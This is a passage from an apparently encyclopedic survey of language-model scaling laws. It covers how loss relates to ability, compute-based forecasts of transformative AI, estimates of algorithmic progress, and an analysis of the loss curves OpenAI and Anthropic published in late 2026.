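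The relation between loss and ability had limits even here. Xia and colleagues combined the predictions of a small and a large model to generate grammatical but implausible text, to which the larger models assigned a lower probability than the smaller ones did. They also warned that the relation might be weaker for models that, unlike the OPT models, were not all trained on the same data with similar methods.

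The training data does seem essential. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a design that does not use attention. When the two had trained on the same data and reached a similar loss, they also had similar losses on many downstream tasks. Lourie and colleagues relied on this correspondence when they compared transformer designs in 2026. It let them treat the design with the lower loss as more capable without predicting scores on particular tasks.

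Several experiments from 2026 show that equal data and equal loss are not always enough. The clearest comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*. In ordinary training, a program averages the changes suggested by several batches of text, which often come from different sources such as web pages and code. Nexus instead applies the changes one after another to a temporary copy of the model, then uses the total as its update. This favors parameters for which different kinds of text suggest similar changes. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same data with and without Nexus, gave these results:

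| Measure | Ordinary training | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, nats | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on other text, nats | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 44% | 59% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 32% | 40% |
| HumanEval, programming | 43% | 47% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

Muon, a different optimizer, lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average score by 2.3 points, while Nexus raised the score by more with almost no change in loss. Nexus's gain was smaller for models with 1 billion parameters, whose average score rose from 21.9% to 23.6% at identical loss. Part of the difference did appear in the loss, but only on text from outside the pretraining mixture (second row of the table).

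Depth and weight decay can also change how loss relates to downstream performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two transformers with about the same number of parameters, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 layers, and the other had 256 layers of half the width. The shallower network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined five groups of models. Within each group, the models had the same size and amount of data but different weight decay. Lower loss usually went with better downstream performance, but in three of the groups some models with lower loss did worse.

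Loss is most informative for comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same method. If two models have different designs or optimizers, a loss gap of a few hundredths of a nat is not enough to tell which is more capable, because a change in method can shift scores as much as that gap would.

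## 2020 to 2026: scaling laws in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters used scaling laws to estimate when AI would transform the economy well before researchers had tested how reliably loss predicts abilities. A dated forecast of this kind needs a trend in training compute, a rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed, a law that turns compute into loss, and a link from loss to ability. Everything except the last link fits into one formula. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute s times as effective. The reducible loss then falls from its present value R₀ to a target R* in this many years:

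t = ln(R₀/R*) / (a·ln(gs))

Here a is the scaling exponent for compute, and gs is the yearly growth in effective compute. These are the times needed to halve the reducible loss under various assumptions:

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Exponent | Years to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.178 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 10 times | 0.178 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 0.178 | 2.2 |
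| 2 times | 3 times | 0.178 | 2.2 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.093 | 3.0 |

Researchers have defended values this far apart for the efficiency gain and the exponent. The target is even less certain, because nobody knows which loss corresponds to a given ability. Under the first row's assumptions, a target ten times lower adds about five years. The formula also assumes that growth continues at a steady rate and that the efficiency gain does not depend on the amount of compute.

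### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, avoided choosing a target loss. The forecast concerns transformative AI (TAI), and its main hypotheses assume that a transformative model would use roughly as much computation as the human brain. A scaling law then gives the amount of training that such a model needs:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training samples a model of that size needs. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience in each sample.

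Cotra's central value for F was 10^16 FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and Cotra thought a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Together, these figures imply a model with 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. The central value was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

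Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback. A model learning to write plausible English needs about one token, and one learning to handle customer calls needs at most minutes. Some abilities that evolution shaped over many generations might require years of experience per sample. Depending on the horizon, the median estimate of training compute ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the lower figure corresponds to about 32 million years of experience.

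Forecasts of training compute also depend on the scaling exponent. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens and about 10^31 FLOP, which happens to match the low end of Cotra's range. Extending Kaplan and colleagues' compute-optimal trend to the same model size gives about 2 trillion tokens and 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less compute.

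Brain size may also be a poor guide to the best model size. A comment on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that more data is very hard for an animal to get, because it would have to live longer to collect it. Evolution might therefore have favored large brains that learn from little data, whereas a developer could train a smaller model on more data.

Cotra combined six hypotheses about the compute requirement. Three used the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, and the others were based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave the six a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Cotra then used trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to convert the compute requirement into a date, with a median of around 2050.

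That date now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the forecast with anticipating the current AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. It puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports an argument that Cotra's date was over a decade too late because the forecast underestimated progress in algorithms and data. On this view, most of the error came from the efficiency term s rather than the scaling law.

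### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, forecast models' abilities directly from their loss. In their method, the Direct Approach, a hypothetical judge reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a human or a model wrote it. They argued that if an expert cannot tell over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

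An ideal judge knows how likely the human and the model are to produce each token. After every token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Starting from even odds, the judge is 99% sure once the odds reach 99 to 1, which takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. If the irreducible loss E equals the entropy of human text, each human-written token supplies evidence equal on average to the reducible loss R:

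tokens needed ≈ 4.6/R

The judge needs 46 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.1 and 460 at 0.01. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, which gives 29 tokens, or about 20 words. The loss does not measure the average evidence per token when the model wrote the text.

The length of text that can fool the judge therefore grows as slowly as the reducible loss falls. The cost of making it ten times longer is 10^(1/a), where a is the exponent for compute:

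| Experiments behind the exponent | Exponent | Compute needed | Years, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.178 | 400,000 times | 5 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.154 | 3 million times | 6 |
| Porian and colleagues, highest | 0.106 | 3 billion times | 9 |
| Porian and colleagues, lowest | 0.092 | 70 billion times | 10 |

Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that human judges need more text than an ideal judge by a constant factor, the slowdown, and gave it a 70% chance of lying between about 10 and 289. With a slowdown of 50, a model with a reducible loss of 0.01 could write a text of 23,000 tokens without being detected. They also had to guess how many tokens a model must write undetected to be transformative, and gave this number a 70% chance of lying between about 3,100 and 142,000.

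The middle values of the two ranges are a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, which together require a reducible loss of about 0.012. With the original Chinchilla constants, which Barnett and Besiroglu used, a compute-optimal run would need about 10^32 FLOP to reach that loss. The constants from the corrected curve fit, which Besiroglu helped produce a year later, lower this by a factor of about 90, to about 10^30 FLOP.

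The guesses about judges matter far more. A slowdown of 289 and a length of 3,100 tokens would require a reducible loss of 0.43, and Chinchilla's was already lower. A slowdown of 10 and a length of 142,000 tokens would require a reducible loss of 0.0003 and about 10^39 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu noticed that their estimates gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, and they adjusted the distribution accordingly. They proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

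They presented the result as an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a human. For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. Evidence that AI reached some ability with much less compute would therefore show that the bound was loose, but it would not refute the method.

The weakest assumption is probably that E equals the entropy of text. A comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the approach, objects that E is only the lowest loss one architecture can reach with one training method and one dataset. The difference matters because the targets are close to zero. Suppose the lowest loss a transformer can reach is 0.03 nats above the true entropy, a gap no larger than the standard error of E in the corrected Chinchilla fit. An ideal judge would then identify the model within about 150 tokens, however much compute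 went into training it.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the efficiency gain s from published results. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older text collection, the Penn Treebank. They added time to Chinchilla's formula so that the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens grew by constant factors each year. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

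Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a million times. Ho and colleagues credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute. They warned that they had not observed a gain that large in their data and that some improvements might work only at large scale. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. Epoch AI cites a later analysis in which the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

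Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute that any model needed to match an ability level, and it includes post-training.
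- Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

Estimates of algorithmic progress that agree may not support one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year and argues that two concern training efficiency while the third concerns inference cost. How efficiently developers can match existing models is also a poor guide to progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and reach a known level of capability with relatively little compute, but this does not show how to surpass the larger model.

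### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. That holds only if the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^−p with the old method and as C^−q with the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new method can reach the same loss with C/f, where:

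f = k·C^(1 − p/q)

The constant k depends on how good each method is at the start. If p and q are equal, f is the same at every scale. In this invented example, p is 0.08, q is 0.10 and the new method halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP:

| Compute with the old method, FLOP | Efficiency gain, f |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.8 |
| 10^18 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 5 |
| 10^23 | 20 |
| 10^25 | 50 |

A developer who tested both methods at 10^16 FLOP would reject the new one, because it needs 25% more compute there. The better method at large scale can look worse in small runs, and small runs can also greatly understate a method's gain at large scale. A developer could not detect either problem from a scaling law fitted to the old method.

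Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM, an earlier network that reads text one token at a time, grew as loss fell. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

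Most later improvements to the transformer, such as new ways of encoding word order, shifted the curve without changing its slope. Their gains also overlapped. The separate gains from all the changes tested, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to 21.7 times, but making the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9 times.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, their results give these gains:

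| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total is 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the same changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. The gain from Chinchilla's rule grows with scale for a different reason, because the rule corrects a split of compute between model size and data that gets steadily worse as total compute increases.

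If this account is right, much of what forecasters measured as algorithmic progress came from running a few old ideas on more compute. The two growth rates in the forecasting formula, g and s, are then linked, so slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency.

The measured rate would also depend on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

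There is little evidence for this account. Epoch AI objected that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for large models depends on an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Scale also cannot explain recent gains that came without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains these gains more easily.

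### Better data or better models?

Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains credited to algorithms came from better training data. Between 2022 and 2024, developers largely kept the same basic model design but filtered web text more carefully and generated more synthetic text. Ho and colleagues could not test this because their formula does not distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

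In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that varied model recipes and training data separately. They took one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching to the newer model recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

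Multiplied together, these gains would come to 44 times. But when the researchers changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Improvements to data and models, like the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, may therefore produce a smaller combined gain than their separate effects suggest.

The experiment supports Beren's argument for small models, but data's larger share may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from careful filtering, while a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it more often. Some changes to the model recipe mainly keep large runs stable or make long inputs practical, which helps little at 10^19 FLOP.

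### How the method of measurement changes the rate

The link between compute and efficiency matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of hardware. Many models of this process compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. If part of the past growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, those models overstate what research could achieve without increasing the size of the runs.

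*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argued that the overstatement is probably small. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could run the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

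The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. In the invented example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, tripling compute raises the efficiency gain by about 25%, while a thousandfold increase quadruples it. This error therefore affects estimates that compare methods many years apart much more than yearly ones. Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and the post calls on them to publish the data needed to check it.

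### Limits on text, power and money

All these forecasts assume that compute keeps growing. If developers keep 20 tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens grows as the square root of compute, so fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the text needed each year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens. By the effective-data formula, four passes through the text would delay a text shortage by about two years at this rate, and unlimited repetition would delay it by only four.

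A forum post about Beren's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will slow as a result. This is a rough guess that can't be tested yet. Synthetic text could delay the shortage, but its value for very large models is uncertain.

Training runs need more power as compute grows, unless chips become more efficient or runs take longer. If a data center performs 10^12 useful operations per joule, a run of 10^28 FLOP over 100 days would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, so a run of the same duration would draw nearly 60 gigawatts. A developer would need more efficient hardware or better algorithms long before it achieved several such halvings.

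Spending on computing shows no sign of a limit yet. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, so growth will probably slow before then. These figures cover all of Anthropic's computing, including inference, so they do not show how fast its largest training runs are growing.

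### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

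| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
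| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The lengths in the third row are how long a task takes a human. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer security, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

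Little of this bears directly on scaling laws, because none of the forecasts Todd scored were about loss. Loss could have followed its predicted curve exactly even if every forecast in the table had failed. Todd blamed the misses partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speedup would last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. A scaling law for pretraining loss does not cover the gains from those models.

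Todd's other explanation is that he had underestimated how quickly growth on a logarithmic scale leads to high scores. On such a scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The power law for accuracy that Krajewski and colleagues fitted also rises slowly at first and then steeply.

Some newer forecasts don't use loss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on the length of tasks that AI can complete. In 2026, three months after the model was published, one of the group's forecasters moved the median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from new AI models. Forecasting from task length avoids the uncertain step from loss to ability, but it assumes that the trend in ability will continue.

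## 2024 to December 2026: the slowdown debate and the loss curves the labs published

Forecasts based on scaling laws assume that developers will keep increasing compute and that loss will keep falling as they do. In late 2024 many observers thought the improvement had stopped. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a conference in December he compared training data to fossil fuel, because the supply is limited and there is only one internet.

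These reports concerned model quality and the supply of text but included no measured losses. They therefore could not show whether the scaling laws had failed, because a model can reach the predicted loss and still disappoint its users.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of one version of GPT-4o. It did not reason at length before answering, and many users thought the improvement too small for the price. Some commentators took it as proof that scaling had reached its limit.

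GPT-4.5's developers disagreed. In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, they said two features define the GPT models: developers can predict the loss on unseen text, and a lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to specify beforehand. They attributed GPT-4.5's better common sense and grasp of nuance to a small further fall in loss. They also said data had become a tighter limit than compute for some parts of the training, which partly supports Sutskever's view.

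The team measured loss on OpenAI's internal code because it was sure that no model had trained on that code. The software company Weights & Biases wrote in its account of the conversation that public benchmarks had become unreliable because training data often includes the same questions or close variants. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's predicted or measured loss, so nobody outside the company could check the forecast.

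### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, meaning models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The test text was again a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The table gives some of the values, with the perplexity calculated from each:

| Model | Loss, nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
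| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Pachocki linked some of these loss levels to abilities. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He made the first connection after the results had appeared, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The second is a forecast, but it is hard to test because it does not name an ability.

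Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before that date and by 0.156 afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded the unreleased model from the fit. If the faster rate continued from that model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, reaching those losses would take about one and a half to two and a half years.

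The slower rate averages over an uneven period. Loss fell by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023. Those releases were at most 15 months apart, so the rate was at least 0.06 nats a year. Loss then fell by less than 0.01 nats between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The rate since February 2026 is seven times the average of the earlier years, but at most about two and a half times the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

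The people who saw a slowdown were therefore right about most of OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5. But the models were not close to the irreducible loss for this code, since the unreleased model's loss is 0.17 nats below o3's. Raschka reads the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued and expects large companies to keep investing in it.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan replied on December 4 with the losses of Anthropic's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, listed many of the values from Anthropic's charts. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number:

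| Model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
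| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss values are about a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean that its models predict text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

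Anthropic's curve also became steeper, though less so than OpenAI's. The loss fell by 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the earlier rate uses only released models and the later one ends with an unreleased model.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

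Neither company published the training compute of each model on its chart, so explanations for the faster fall rely on indirect evidence. Several could be true at once.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is long enough for another large training run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research while also using compute it couldn't use before.

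The developers of GPT-4.5 had described obstacles of this kind in 2025. No single cluster was large enough for the run, so they spread it over several. They also said that training with ten times more compute would require systems that tolerate hardware failures better. gw criticizes METR for leaving the catch-up explanation out of its analysis and considers it the default explanation. The catch-up explanation fits the long flat stretch in OpenAI's curve well, but most of the evidence for it is that the dates match.

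Compute is less likely to explain Anthropic's results. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law study, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. 机器之心 reports that this includes models that advanced the frontier. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms. But neither he nor McCandlish appears to have given the compute for earlier Claude models, so Anthropic's training runs may still have grown severalfold.

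AI systems may have helped researchers find better training methods. METR studied this possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot use the assessment to work out how much AI contributed to the fall in loss.

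*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of pretraining breakthroughs, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. Such a burst would come too late to explain the change in February 2026.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance explains a similar acceleration in Anthropic's ability scores. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later. This could reasonably explain the ability scores, but not directly the loss, because the company measures the base model before reinforcement learning.

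Toby Ord objected to the chart because OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. If he is right, part of the fall in loss comes from this shift toward code, not from better prediction in general. Raschka mentions the proportion of code among the things developers still have to work out.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* weakens this objection. Ivanov measured the losses of openly available models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. Models that did well on one kind of text usually did well on the others, although results on individual datasets varied more. This does not rule out a special emphasis on code at OpenAI. A chart of the same 13 models on ordinary prose would test that more directly.

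OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 4% fewer tokens for the same code. Each token then covers more text, so a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.868 per old token. Without a correction, the chart would hide an improvement of about 0.04 nats over GPT-4. This could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

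Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. OpenAI tested all the models on the same code, so an unusually hard sample would raise every model's loss and have little effect on the curve's shape. A small sample could easily produce a difference as small as the 0.002 nats between GPT-4o and o3, but the fall of 0.14 nats from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is much harder to explain this way.

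### Why a chart against date cannot test a law in compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute for a fixed training method and dataset. From one date to the next, a company usually changes all three. As in the forecasting formula, let R be the reducible loss, a the scaling exponent and gs the yearly growth in effective compute. If R is proportional to effective compute to the power −a, then:

yearly fall in loss = a·R·ln(gs)

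OpenAI's chart gives only the left side. Finding R requires an estimate of the floor, and nobody has published one for this code. The table shows how much this matters. It uses the two rates from METR's analysis, a loss of 0.9 and the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, which may not hold for OpenAI's code:

| Assumed floor, nats | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth afterward |
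|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 19 times |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times | 80 times |

Fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency would together give 12-fold growth a year. The chart is consistent with a floor between 0.5 and 0.6, and also with a floor of 0.7. If the floor is between 0.5 and 0.6, the rate since February 2026 is about the predicted 12-fold a year, and the slow period before it is unusual. If the floor is 0.7, the recent rate is far higher than predicted.

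GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. OpenAI uses a full step in its model numbers to mean about 100 times the compute, so the half step from GPT-4 suggests about ten times. With an exponent of 0.178, that increase should remove a third of the reducible loss. The measured loss fell by about 0.034 nats, so GPT-4's reducible loss would have been about 0.10 nats and the floor about 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already well below that floor.

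At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. The exponent may be smaller for this code, or GPT-4.5 may have used its compute inefficiently. The new tokenizer may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's improvement. Better training data may also have lowered the floor for later models. OpenAI's chart cannot show which of these explanations are correct.

Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help, but differences between points from different years would still reflect both more compute and better methods. To separate the two effects, a company could train a series of small and medium-sized models with each year's method and publish every model's parameters, tokens, compute and loss. Reporting loss per byte of text would remove most of the tokenizer's effect.

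The series would have to cover a wide range of compute, because some methods help more in larger runs. For the largest models, the most direct test is a forecast that the company makes without using any results from the run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss.

The timing of training runs can also reflect business decisions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A temporary plateau in Anthropic's loss in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that scaling has stopped working.

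### What the loss misses

OpenAI's models also show that ability can rise with almost no change in loss. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and scores 127 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either model, 0.876, and scores 137. Anthropic's scores differ slightly from the public ones, where Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.

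Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with equal losses but ability scores 10.5 points apart. Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but also a lower ability score. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models, in addition to a one-off jump when they first appeared. Much of that progress came while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

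A given fall in loss has also not corresponded to a fixed gain in ability since OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. 机器之心 reports that METR estimated that the fall in loss had sped up by 4 to 10 times, but found no comparable acceleration in ECI scores.

Ivanov's study tried to measure how fast models improve when loss stays the same. It covered 19 open reasoning models that developers released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model on text from after the training data ended and corrected it for the tokenizer. Ivanov then fitted this formula:

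ECI = constant − b × loss + 6.9 × years

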